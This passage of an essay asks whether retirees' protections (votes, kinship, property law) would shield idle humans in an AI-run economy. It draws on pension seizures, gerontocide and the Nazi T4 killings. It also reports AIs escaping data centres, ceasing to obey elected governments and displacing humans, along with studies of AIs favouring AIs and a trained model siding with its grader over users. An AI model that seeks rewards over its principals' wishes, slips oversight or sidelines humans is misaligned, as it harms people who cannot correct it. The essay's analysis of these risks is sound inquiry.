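Retirees can also influence governments without voting. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, argue that old people are more single-minded in their politics, and cite surveys of political participation across countries as support. Retired people have time to lobby and fewer other issues to distract them, while workers resist less because they will be old one day. In 1997 Fortune magazine asked 329 Washington insiders to rate 120 lobby groups, and the American Association of Retired Persons ranked first. Lobbying could explain why pensions are similar under different political systems, but retirees in Franco's Spain probably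 had far less influence than this American lobby.

### Parents

Before governments paid pensions, old people who couldn't work relied mainly on their savings or their families. A worker may support pensions because she would otherwise have to pay for her parents herself.

If three siblings would each have given their retired mother $5,000 of the $15,000 she needs every year, they lose nothing when the government collects $5,000 from each of them and pays it to her. They may prefer this arrangement, because no sibling can leave the other two to pay. The arrangement also prevents their mother from deliberately saving too little because she knows her children will rescue her, a problem that several of the models in Galasso and Profeta's survey address.

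This explanation fits the evidence from dictatorships, because people have parents under every political system. Mulligan and colleagues describe several such theories, in which the state takes over care that families used to provide. These theories correctly predict that pension spending depends on the age of a country's population and its income, rather than on whether it holds elections.

Family affection doesn't easily explain why workers also pay for strangers. A worker whose parents are dead or rich saves nothing when the state supports other people's parents, and retirees without children receive pensions too. Perhaps workers with needy parents are numerous enough to decide the policy for everyone, or perhaps a general rule is easier to run than one that checks who has children. It is also unclear how strong the affection has to be. The three siblings would have supported their mother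 anyway. Tabellini's workers, however, care too little about their parents to give them anything, and will vote for a pension only if richer people pay most of it.

### Desert and promises

Many people would say that retirees deserve their pensions because they worked and paid for the previous generation. The designers of pension rules seem to have had this in mind. Besides linking pensions to past wages, about 97 percent of countries fund them with a special payroll tax, so a worker can think of her contributions as buying something.

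But politicians might choose the same rules for other reasons. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin argue that higher earners would lose more by giving up work, so a lobby that wants its members to retire will favour paying higher earners more. Desert also makes it hard to explain support for the first recipients of a pay-as-you-go pension, who have paid little or nothing into it, though voters might feel that a lifetime of work or raising children was contribution enough.

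The treatment of prisoners and emigrants is a rough test of whether workers support retirees because they think retirees deserve it or because retirees have political power. In 1983 the US stopped paying old-age pensions to people in prison, although many of them had contributed like everyone else. Voters may have thought criminals undeserving, or prisoners may have been too weak politically to object. But governments commonly pay full pensions to people who have retired abroad, at least in countries that do the same in return. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin think this is hard to explain with purely political theories, because emigrants have little political influence. It is easier to explain if governments feel bound to keep a promise to people who have paid, though current workers may also want to be able to retire abroad themselves.

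Respect for the law and the prospect of a fine help explain why an individual worker pays her contributions, but they don't explain why the majority keeps pension laws in place. A country could legally abolish its pensions. Tabellini points out that governments have changed pension laws repeatedly, and Galasso and Profeta note that no constitution in practice gives the old a veto over such changes.

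### Why retirees keep their own property

The law is a better explanation for why retirees keep their houses and savings than for why they receive state pensions. Workers pay for those pensions, but a retired woman's house costs them nothing, and the same law protects their own houses.

A worker can therefore want retirees' property to be safe without expecting to grow old. Suppose a 40-year-old homeowner has an illness that will kill him before he is 60. He has no selfish reason to pay for pensions, but he still has a good reason to oppose a law that lets the government take houses from their owners. He might not object if the law applied only to people over 65, but most homeowners expect to reach that age, and many workers hope to inherit a house from someone over 65.

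Governments often seem to protect what retirees own. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin examined 89 countries and found that only two adjusted state pensions for income from sources other than work. Many countries reduced or stopped the pension of anyone who kept working, but a retiree with a large portfolio typically got the same pension as a former colleague with none. The US and some other countries also give old people exemptions from taxes on property and capital gains. This is evidence of favourable treatment but not of the motive for it, and old property owners may simply be good at lobbying.

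Assets a government sets aside for future pensions are less secure than assets retirees hold themselves. Chile, Germany and Sweden all began with pension systems that were supposed to be funded, but politicians soon made them pay-as-you-go. America's 1935 law also provided for partial funding, but Congress abandoned this plan in 1939. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin know of no public system that has stayed fully funded for long. Retirees in these systems did not necessarily lose their pensions, but the pensions were no longer backed by assets.

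### Which explanations fit best

Of the five explanations, the evidence counts most against voting, at least as a requirement for having pensions. It better supports explanations that work under any government, such as workers' own ageing and their ties to their parents. Both of these fit the finding that pension spending depends mainly on how old and how rich a country is. But neither guarantees support for retirees, because some societies have seized pensions or even killed old people, although their workers also had parents and expected to grow old.

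The evidence doesn't show how much each of these motives contributes. Workers in both Franco's Spain and democratic Italy expected to grow old, probably had parents to worry about, and may well have thought that old people had earned some rest, so comparing the two countries cannot show what would happen if one of these motives disappeared. Surveys have a similar problem, because a young woman who opposes pension cuts may be thinking of her mother, her own old age or fairness, and quite possibly all three. To separate the motives properly, researchers would need to observe workers who did not age or who had never had parents, and no human society has such workers.

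## What has happened to old people when those protections failed?

Even where workers had parents and expected to grow old, governments have taken over pension funds, inflation has destroyed savings, and some communities have killed old people who could no longer look after themselves.

### Pension funds

In 1994 Argentina began letting workers save for retirement in individual accounts with private pension funds. In October 2008, during the global financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over the funds. PBS's *Argentina Responds to Global Financial Crisis* (2008) reported that they held about $30 billion for 9.5 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, and that their investments had lost an average of 40 percent of their value that year. The final law transferred $23 billion to the state, according to the Associated Press's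 *Argentina Makes Pension Fund Takeover Official* (2008), which works out to about $2,400 per account.

In return, the state promised account holders "equal or greater" pensions compared with those under the private system. The law therefore replaced savings they owned with a government transfer. People who had already retired kept an income. Workers had more to lose, since they gave up assets for a promise that a later government could change. Analysts cited in MercoPress' *Government hails nationalization of pension funds* (2008) thought the change could protect members from short-term market chaos but limit their long-term income.

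Critics doubted that the government wanted to protect anyone. The opposition leader Elisa Carrió accused it of trying to "loot the funds of pensioners", and the pension funds' association warned that nationalisation would discourage investment in Argentina (MercoPress, 2008). The Senate nevertheless approved the law by 46 votes to 18, about a month after the announcement. The Supreme Court upheld the takeover in 2013, according to *Propiedad y seguridad social en un fallo de la Corte Suprema argentina* (2015).

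The courts were more helpful to people who had saved extra. About 375,000 members had accounts containing voluntary contributions or additional ones from their employers. The 2008 law included a way to return this money, but the government never used it. Notife's *AFJP* describes court orders to return voluntary contributions after a long wait. Judges apparently found it easier to treat voluntary savings than compulsory ones as private property.

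Those of the 9.5 million people whose private accounts would have paid very little may have been better off with the state's promise. The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, argues that private pensions had disappointed in many countries and that the share of people covered in Argentina had fallen by more than 20 percent.

*Reversing pension privatization*, by Ortiz, Durán Valverde and colleagues, counts 30 countries that fully or partly privatised their compulsory pensions between 1981 and 2014. By 2018, 18 of them, including Argentina, had reversed the change. Some of the 18 redirected only future contributions, so fewer than 18 took over existing accounts.

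Hungary pressured individual savers to give up their private pensions. In late 2010 about 3 million Hungarians had private pension accounts, worth around a tenth of the country's annual output. Under a new law, anyone who wanted to keep an account had to apply in person by the end of January 2011 and would stop building up a state pension, even though employers would keep paying contributions to the state. About 97 percent gave up their accounts. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint about the change in 2013.

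In 2014 Poland took 51.5 percent of the assets in its private pension funds, about 153 billion zlotys, and gave savers matching credits in the state pension system. Most of these assets were government bonds, so the state cancelled its own debts and replaced them with pension promises. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer in 2015.

In all three countries the savers could vote, and there were enough of them to matter in an election. Perhaps they didn't resist harder because most were years from retirement and had been promised a pension in place of the account. Taking 2,400 dollars in cash from each of 9.5 million people would probably have been much harder.

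### Cuts and inflation

Greek pensioners lost income immediately. After 2010 the government could no longer borrow normally and its lenders demanded lower spending, so the government reduced pensions several times and abolished the holiday bonuses that many pensioners relied on. A 2012 law cut pensions above €1,000 a month by 5 to 20 percent, with the largest pensions cut the most.

Greek pensioners had votes, grown children and a history of contributions, but the government still cut their pensions. In 2015 Greece's highest administrative court ruled the 2012 cuts unconstitutional, but did not order the government to repay what pensioners had already lost. After another ruling in 2020, the government repaid about €1.4 billion, which covered only 11 months of cuts.

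Inflation can wipe out savings without a law seizing them. When Germany replaced its currency in November 1923, one new mark was worth a trillion old ones. A retired shopkeeper who had saved 50,000 marks before the First World War, then a comfortable sum, could not have exchanged it for a single pfennig. People who owned houses or factories still had them, but people who had lent money lost nearly all of it. Borrowers gained what the lenders lost, and the largest borrower was the German state.

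German savers got some compensation. The country's supreme court ruled in November 1923 that borrowers could not pay off old mortgages in worthless paper marks, and a 1925 law restored many mortgages to 25 percent of their original value. Savings accounts generally recovered less.

In Russia, consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, after the government lifted controls on most of them. A pensioner who kept 1,000 roubles at home all year could buy in December only what 38 roubles had bought in January. A 1995 law recognised Soviet-era savings as state debt, but governments have repaid only part of it, beginning with the oldest savers.

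In Germany and Russia, the same rules applied to savers of every age, but a 30-year-old who lost her savings still had decades to earn more, and a retiree did not. Shared institutions therefore protect retirees best when younger people hold the same kinds of assets and would suffer as much from losing them. This is true of houses, but less so of bonds and savings accounts.

### Old people in societies without pensions

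For most of history, old people had no pensions. In 1945 Leo Simmons published a survey of how 71 societies treated the old, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. In *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, Baker and Jacobsen (2024) turned his data into indices and looked for features that correlated with good treatment, meaning respect, distinction and support from family.

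Old people fared better where they were useful. Good treatment had a correlation of 0.43 with how much knowledge and advice they provided, and 0.38 with how much they contributed to direct production, such as childcare, farming and trade. It was also associated with holding positions such as chief or judge. Its correlation with an index of how open the economy was, which combines property rights, trade and the use of money, was only 0.05.

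This result suggests that property rules may not protect people who are no longer useful. But the index measured whether a society had property and markets, and old people might live in such a society without owning anything. Simmons himself thought that property rights had been "lifesavers for the aged", and described old people in several societies who had built up herds or controlled land. The data are also patchy, and with only 71 societies Baker and Jacobsen could do little more than compare pairs of traits.

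Some hunter-gatherer groups supported the old without giving them property. They shared food widely and often had taboos that happened to favour old people. The Chukchi of Siberia, for example, believed that reindeer milk harmed the young. Simmons noted that old people often manipulated such taboos to their advantage. Parents also had to teach children to respect the old, and Simmons thought this respect came from social discipline rather than instinct.

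Other societies hastened old people's deaths. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) cites surveys by Simmons and later anthropologists in which over a third of pre-industrial societies withdrew food from old people, abandoned them or killed them. *Gerontocide*, by the Union of International Associations, compares about 95 societies and reports that 13 killed infirm old people and 9 abandoned them. That is less than a quarter, but it doesn't count societies that withdrew food.

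These figures are shares of societies, and nobody knows what share of old people died this way. A society could count as one that killed the old because an ethnographer heard that it had happened during a single famine. Still, the figures show that the practice was not limited to a few unusual peoples.

Anthropologists Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman, who compared nonindustrial societies in the early 1980s, distinguished between old people who were still able and those who had become decrepit. The same society might honour the first group and neglect or kill the second. *The Perception and Experience of Aging*, a textbook chapter, similarly contrasts the "young-old", whom many societies respected and sometimes venerated as priests, with the "old-old", whom some abused or left to die. According to *Status of Older People*, an encyclopedia article on tribal societies, Glascock and Feinman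 also found that people most commonly entered old age when their social or economic role changed. People were therefore often safe when they first became old, and the danger came later, when they needed a lot of care and could give little back.

Property and respect evidently did not protect old people among the Chukchi for life. They could own animals and had milk that the young would not drink, yet Miguel includes the Chukchi among the groups that anthropologists believe hastened old people's deaths.

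Modern retirees include both groups. Many 68-year-olds look after grandchildren and could return to work if they had to, while many 90-year-olds need help to get dressed. If AIs did every job better than humans, even a fit 30-year-old could look to them more like a 90-year-old than a 68-year-old.

### Witch killings in Tanzania

Edward Miguel studied Meatu, a poor rural district in western Tanzania. He and his team asked officials in 67 villages about murders, droughts, floods and epidemics between 1992 and 2002. They recorded 65 murders of supposed witches and 68 other murders. Of the supposed witches whose details they collected, 96 percent were women and the average age was about 58, in a country where life expectancy was 51. A woman over 50 had about a 1 in 500 chance each year of being killed or attacked as a witch.

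Having a family did not keep these women safe. Almost all of them had relatives in the village, 87 percent lived with other people, and relatives were typically responsible for the killings. In 1987 Tanzania's president, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, told a rally in the district that people were killing their own mothers and grandmothers.

Witch murders were about twice as common in years of drought or flood as in other years. Extreme rainfall reduced average income by roughly 25 percent in the one year for which Miguel had income data. Epidemics, which did not reduce income, had no clear effect on witch murders, although villagers most often accused witches of causing illness and death. Other murders did not rise with extreme rainfall, so a general collapse of law and order is unlikely to explain the increase in witch murders.

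The result is persuasive because a village's rainfall changes much more from year to year than its beliefs and families do. But when Miguel also adjusted for events that affected the whole district in a particular year, the estimated effect fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. He also relied on officials' memories of the weather, though these agreed fairly well with records from the district's one rainfall station.

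The killings don't seem to have been necessary for anyone's survival. Maize cost about 11 US cents a kilogram, which even the poorest households could usually afford, and many killings took place in June and July, when some of the new harvest was coming in. Poor families may have found an old woman costly to support in a bad year, and a sincere belief in witchcraft may have made killing her easier to justify.

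Poverty alone doesn't explain the killings. Much of Tanzania is poor and dry, but the regions where the Sukuma people lived had two-thirds of the country's reported witch killings and 12 percent of its population. Within Meatu, the killings that followed bad weather were concentrated in villages where more people practised traditional religions.

The old men of Meatu were much safer than the old women. Most of them sat on the village council of male elders, so they could give their households political influence. They had also usually stayed in the village where they were born, while women moved away from their siblings and childhood friends when they married. A young man in Meatu could reasonably expect to become an elder himself and was unlikely to be among the accused, so the prospect of old age gave him little selfish reason to protect old women.

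The law formally protected these women. Witchcraft accusations had been illegal since 1928, and murder was a crime. But police arrested 1,622 people over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s, and courts convicted only seven of them. Witnesses were hard to find, partly because relatives were often involved, and politicians who acted against the killers risked appearing to side with witches.

Miguel suggests paying old women a regular pension, which would make them an asset to their households. Witch killings fell dramatically in one South African province after an old-age pension was introduced in the early 1990s, but so much else changed there in those years that the pension may not have been the cause. If it was, the payments themselves protected the people who received them. Idle humans with an income from elsewhere might similarly be less of a burden on whoever lived alongside them.

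### The Nazi killing of patients

The Nazi "euthanasia" programme targeted people with mental and physical disabilities, most of them in institutions. Its victims were generally not retirees, but they depended on others for support. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* describes the regime's two official reasons for killing them: it considered them genetically defective and a financial burden on society.

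In autumn 1939 the organisers sent questionnaires to hospitals and nursing homes, including homes for old people. The forms looked like a request for statistics but put suspicious emphasis on each patient's ability to work. Teams of three doctors then used the forms to decide who would die. From January 1940, buses and trains took the selected patients to one of six killing centres with gas chambers. By August 1941 the organisers had counted 70,273 deaths.

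Patients who could work productively and without supervision were the most likely to survive, while those who needed a lot of care were in greater danger, according to T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, a page from the German memorial to the victims. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference. This suggests that doctors chose among patients more for economic reasons than for racial ones.

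Even patients who could work were sometimes killed. *Der Umgang mit Angehörigen der Opfer der Aktion „T4“ durch die NS-Behörden* (Schmidt-Michel and Müller, 2018) quotes a letter about Friedrich Stephan, a patient at the Weissenau asylum in Württemberg. In May 1940 his brother-in-law, a local official, wrote that Stephan worked all week, often alone, and no longer needed to be in an institution. Stephan was already dead when the asylum replied that it had been considering a trial discharge but had sent him away on a transport the day before.

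Families offered some protection. T4-Denkmal's *Family members* explains that doctors were especially likely to select patients who had lost contact with their relatives after years in institutions. Relatives sometimes saved a patient by protesting or by collecting them at the last minute, though this depended mostly on the attitude of the asylum's director and the authorities. An asylum doctor recalled after the war that some senior Nazi Party members had rescued their own mentally ill relatives.

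Other families were relieved when a patient died. The historian Götz Aly has argued that relatives silently consented to the killings. Schmidt-Michel and Müller think this is too sweeping, and in 110 victims' files they found only one relative who had tried to have a patient killed. This doesn't refute Aly, because silent consent would leave no trace in a file. But other records show that many families were frightened and tried to keep patients at home. Weissenau admitted 137 patients in the first half of 1940 and only 86 in the second, after rumours of the killings had spread. The authorities responded in September by forbidding asylums to discharge patients without official permission.

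The most famous protest came from Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster. Von Galen (1941), in *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, reminded his congregation that murder was still a capital crime and that the victims were "members of our families". He had reported the planned killings to the state prosecutor and the police but had not heard of either taking action. In another passage, quoted in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities*, he warned that if people could kill the unproductive, "then woe betide us all when we become old and frail".

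One official proposed hanging the bishop for the sermon, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, worried that the regime would lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, during the war if it punished him. Less prominent critics had less protection. Paul Gerhard Braune, a Protestant pastor who sent Hitler a memorandum on the killings in 1940, spent three months in custody, according to T4-Denkmal's *Church representatives*.

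Hitler ordered a halt on 24 August 1941, three weeks after the sermon. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *"Euthanasia" Killings* attributes the halt only in part to Galen's protest. The end of killing at the Grafeneck centre in Württemberg in December 1940 also had mixed causes. The public had been protesting, but the killers had already murdered half of the region's asylum patients, and the programme moved elsewhere.

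The killing of disabled children continued during the halt, and in August 1942 medical staff resumed killing adults with drug overdoses, injections and starvation, at many institutions instead of a few. Their victims eventually included geriatric patients. Historians estimate that the programme killed 250,000 people, most of them outside the centralised operation that Hitler had halted. Protest made the killing more secretive and may have slowed it for a while.

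In occupied Poland and nearby territories, SS and police units shot or gassed about 30,000 patients by autumn 1941 to make room for ethnic German settlers. The SS and the army used some of the emptied hospitals as barracks. The SS seems to have acted there mainly for economic and material reasons. Presumably few of these patients had relatives whose support the regime feared losing.

### Which protections were missing

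When these protections fail, old people lose money much more often than their lives, at least in modern states. Even well-functioning democracies reduce pensions or take over pension funds when they are short of money. Large-scale killings of old people have happened under a dictatorship at war, in very poor villages and in small societies that sometimes ran out of food. So the premise that working people seldom kill retirees or take their property is fairly accurate for lives and houses in rich countries, but too optimistic for pensions.

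Savers and pensioners in Argentina, Hungary, Poland and Greece had votes and courts, but they did not control their money, because a state or a handful of regulated funds held it. Those in Germany and Russia lacked a stable currency. The women of Meatu had relatives but little property, no seats on the council and no effective police. German patients had no vote that counted and no court willing to help, and many had also lost touch with their families.

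The pension takeovers are some evidence against Hanson's idea that people spare retirees partly to avoid damaging shared institutions. Argentina's pension funds warned of such damage, and the government took the money anyway. Perhaps the state's promises made the takeover look less like robbery. If so, owners may have little to fear from an expropriation that leaves them with a decent income. But idle humans would have to trust AIs to keep such promises for as long as the humans needed them.

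These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often retirees come to harm, because most are well known for what went wrong, and historians write less about countries that paid every pension on time for 80 years. Several protections also tended to fail together, so it is hard to tell which failure mattered most. Comparisons among patients under the same regime are more informative, but patients whose families still visited may also have been less ill, and so more likely to survive even without the visits.

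The evidence from Meatu is better on this point because the same villages went through good years and bad ones. It suggests that old people's safety can depend on how easily others can support them. This has rarely been tested in rich countries, which have been able to feed their retirees easily for decades. Greece came closer to such a test than most after 2010, when its pensioners lost part of their income but the state kept paying the rest.

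## Which of retirees' protections would humans have among AIs?

Young people could gain quite a lot, at least at first, from a law to kill all retirees and share out their property. Critics of the retiree comparison give three reasons why nobody proposes such a law: young people want to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organise against old people who hold a good deal of power. The critics think only the last reason might apply to AIs, and they doubt that AIs much cleverer than humans would find organising difficult for long.

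AIs could displace humans legally. Suppose a woman lives on $60,000 a year from her shares, in a house on land that a data centre operator would rent for $200,000 a year. If a new law taxed land at its full rental value, she would owe $200,000 a year and would have to leave. She would face a similar tax anywhere else that AIs wanted to build. AIs would owe the same tax, but they could use the land to earn the money. Many humans would have nowhere affordable to live, even though the tax did not single them out.

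History also gives the critics some support, because property law can work well for centuries for the people it covers while leaving out a very large class of others. Slave societies often had courts, contracts and fairly secure property for everyone who was not a slave. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a husband took control of most of his wife's property when they married.

If the critics are right, the safety of retirees is poor evidence that humans would be safe among AIs. Humans might still be safe, because they might have protections of their own. Retirees are protected partly because workers expect to grow old themselves, a reason AIs could share only if they expected newer models to replace them. Apart from that, the protections in dispute are votes, relatives and shared norms.

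### Votes

Retirees need allies to win anything by voting, but humans would start out with all the votes, since no AI votes in any national election. The objection therefore applies only if AIs gain political rights or if human votes stop controlling the institutions that enforce the law.

Proposals for AI rights tend to leave out voting. The rights Assadi lists in his AXRP interview are all economic. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to seek more autonomy, either by escaping from data centres or by persuading humans to grant them rights. Its examples of such rights are economic and legal, such as owning property and bringing claims in court.

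Economic rights may not stay separate from political ones, though. Married women in England gained full control of their own property in 1882, and the first women voted in a general election in 1918. AIs with money could pay for lobbying and advertising long before anyone let them vote, and they might be persuasive enough to influence politics without spending anything.

If AIs got the vote on equal terms, humans would lose their political power almost at once, because software is easy to copy. In an electorate of 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AIs, humans would have 0.1 percent of the votes. A government could try to limit the number of AI voters, but it would first have to decide whether a thousand copies of the same model count as one voter or a thousand.

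Hanson advises humans and robots to share institutions, and his 2010 post about Chalmers, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that those institutions should formally treat the two groups as similarly as possible. An electorate that admits only humans would treat them very differently, though he may not have had elections in mind. But if humans and AIs voted on equal terms, AIs could pass the land tax whenever they liked. One reader of the post made a related point by imagining socially conservative robots that opposed free markets. Hanson thinks other people's values matter fairly little if they trade with you and obey the law. That is plausible for a foreign supplier, but less so for a fellow voter, who can change the law.

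Human votes could also stop mattering even if only humans could vote. A pensioner's vote helps her because officials pay out what parliament has decided and the police would arrest an official who kept the money. If AIs ran the payments and the police, elections would protect humans only as long as the AIs carried out the results.

The human monopoly on voting is a real advantage, but in the imagined economy it would depend on AIs being disposed to obey elected governments. Democracies spend no more on pensions than equally rich and equally old dictatorships, which might suggest that votes do little to protect retirees. But officials and soldiers in Franco's Spain had parents and were getting older themselves, so they had their own reasons to support pensions. Votes may matter much more when the workforce is made up of AIs, which have neither motive, though we can't test this by comparing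 human governments.

### Kinship

Humans make AIs and train them on human writing, and Hanson has called them our descendants, though they are not our children in the ordinary sense. If "descendants" is the right word, humans would be something like the AIs' ageing parents, and the comparison with retirees would fit better than its critics think.

Descent alone probably gives retirees very little protection. A woman who learns at 40 that a stranger is her biological father may be curious about him, but she is unlikely to start supporting him financially. Adopted children often look after the people who raised them, seemingly because they shared a life and because humans evolved a capacity for attachment. AIs have human origins, but they weren't raised in families, and they have no ancestors who survived because their relatives were loyal.

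Even among humans, evolution does little to protect ageing parents. It favours caring for young children, who may have children of their own, more strongly than caring for parents who will have no more. If Leo Simmons was right that respect for the old comes from social discipline rather than instinct, descent looks even less useful as a protection, but people might be able to teach AIs to respect humans, as many societies have had to teach children to respect the old.

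AIs might instead feel close to humans because their minds are similar. The LessWrong forum discussion *varieties of doom* suggests that a superintelligence organised like a human mind might regard similar minds it could talk to as "something analogous to near kin", but concedes that humans aren't nice to all such minds. Relying on similarity is also risky for humans because an AI would presumably have more in common with other AIs.

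### Do models favour other AIs?

Several groups of researchers have tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, favour AIs over humans. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues adapted a method from hiring studies, in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write their own descriptions of each. They then gave each model both descriptions of an item and asked it to choose which product, paper or film to recommend. They repeated each comparison with the order reversed.

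The models usually preferred the version that a model had written. A small group of human judges, who didn't know who had written what, had weaker preferences or the opposite ones:

| Item | Writer of the AI version | Models choosing it | Humans choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
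| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human figures matter because GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts than scientists do, and the human judges also preferred its abstracts. But there were only 13 judges, all research assistants, with six for each type of item. The gap for products is so wide that a larger group would probably have confirmed it, but the gaps for films could easily be noise. Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first. Reversing the order keeps this from favouring either writer, but it pulls the results towards 50 percent, so the models' real preferences may be stronger than the table shows.

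It is less clear that the models' choices reflected loyalty. Nobody told the models which descriptions came from an AI, and *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) questioned whether they were responding to AI authorship as such. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the human texts were real and that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts. This makes it less likely that the models were just rejecting bad writing, but they may still have been selecting for style without identifying who had written the text.

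A later analysis supports this interpretation. If models were loyal to their own kind, one might expect each to be most loyal to itself. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices and measured how much more each model liked its own text than predicted by the text's popularity with all five models and the model's general liking for AI text. The average difference was 1.9 percentage points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The method would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. Models therefore seem to share a taste in prose rather than recognise and favour their own work. However, the analysis can't rule out equal loyalty to all AIs, which would produce the same result.

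AIs' preference for AI-written prose could still harm humans. Laurito and colleagues worry that people will have to pay for AI help with their writing to get fair treatment, which they call a "gate tax". Idle humans would have little to sell, but they would have to write to insurers, tax offices and courts run by AIs. A widow who disputed a bill in her own words might lose to a company whose AI had written its reply. She could fix this fairly cheaply by asking an AI to write her letter, if she had access to one.

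Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models also favour AI as a subject. Changing a job's title to an AI-related one, and nothing else, raised the models' salary predictions by about 10 percent. This is hardly evidence of a bias against humans, since humans hold these jobs. The models may just have been trained on many enthusiastic articles about AI.

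### What happens when models know who is human

In two studies, researchers told models explicitly who was human. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions that each had one correct answer, and told them that seven other participants had all given the same answer, which was wrong. Models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4 percent when they were labeled "AI assistant" and 11.8 percent when they were labeled "human". The difference between the "human" label and no label was not significant.

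The models did resist other kinds of outsider. When the researchers assigned a model to a meaningless Group Blue, it adopted wrong answers from Group Green only 4.2 percent of the time. For wrong answers from a different family of AI models, the figure was 6.9 percent. So these models gave extra weight to fellow AIs, but they did not discount humans' answers as much as those of other outsiders. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that models may treat unlabelled participants as human by default, in which case the human label added no information. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of the differences between groups disappeared.

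*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents share things, which is closer to retirees' situation than whether agents trust people's answers. The researchers split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and asked each agent to divide points between two others, choosing from 13 possible divisions. A larger share for one recipient always meant a smaller share for the other. The agents consistently favoured their own group. When the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared and the agents chose roughly even divisions.

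This is encouraging, though the agents lost nothing by giving away points, whereas supporting billions of idle humans would use up land and energy that AIs might want. The agents also went back to favouring their own group when they were unsure whether the other party was really human. Wang and colleagues think models learn group loyalty from the enormous amount of human writing about "us" and "them", and separately learn a norm of fairness towards humans, which has an effect only when they recognise a human. In an AI economy most people would deal with AIs through a screen or another piece of software, so they would need a reliable way to prove that they were human.

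The models in these experiments were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Laurito and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and Soffer and colleagues used only models whose weights anyone can download.

### What else human writing teaches

If AIs learn to respect humans partly from human writing, they may also learn how humans treat less capable creatures. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models about a thousand remarks that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86 percent of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34 percent morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur much more often than for meat, as many people in Western countries do. The models had apparently absorbed the usual human view that an intelligent species may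 do largely as it likes with the animals it eats, which humans would not want AIs to apply to them.

The same researchers gave models dilemmas about whom to save. Models chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But when an animal and a human had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to choose the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend on mental capacity rather than species. They did not ask about AIs, but an AI that ranked everyone by mental capacity would presumably put itself and other AIs well above humans.

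Retirees benefit from a norm that a person's claims don't depend on ability. A man with severe dementia keeps his house and his pension because he is a person and a citizen. Idle humans would need AIs to learn this norm. Human writing contains a lot of support for it, but usually as a norm among humans.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that language models have coherent systems of values, which go beyond repeating biases from their training. Coherent moral preferences would be harder to dismiss as accidents of how researchers word their questions, but they could be good or bad for humans.

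### Training AIs to care

Developers also try to shape the values their models learn from human writing. In its constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and the people its actions affect, and to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to the magazine THE Journal, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

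If every AI obeyed humans, as Microsoft wants, humans would be in full control, and nobody would need to ask whether AIs would tolerate them. But obedience mainly protects the people who give the orders. If AIs cared about humans, that could protect even people who had no power over AIs, which is the position of humans in the retiree comparison. That care would have to last much longer than the current period of AI development.

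Training doesn't always produce the motives that developers want. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

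The run included no safety training, so we can't infer from the result how the released model would behave. But it suggests one way trained kindness could differ from a daughter's affection for her father, which usually lasts even if nobody rewards it. A model might treat pensioners well because its grader gives high scores for doing so. In the imagined economy, AIs would do most of the work of training new AIs, including designing the graders, and they might see no reason to reward kindness to pensioners.

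Caring about humans might also conflict with AIs' own interests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared ways of training models and found a substantial trade-off between making them less dangerous to humanity and giving them the beliefs and dispositions they would need to flourish, if they can have wellbeing at all. Human workers can support retirees and still pursue their own ambitions, because pensions take only part of their wages. If AIs had to give up more than workers do, people who believed that AIs have wellbeing might want to relax the training that makes them less dangerous. Some of these people would probably also want AIs to have political rights, so humans could lose the protection of both votes and trained norms for the same reason.

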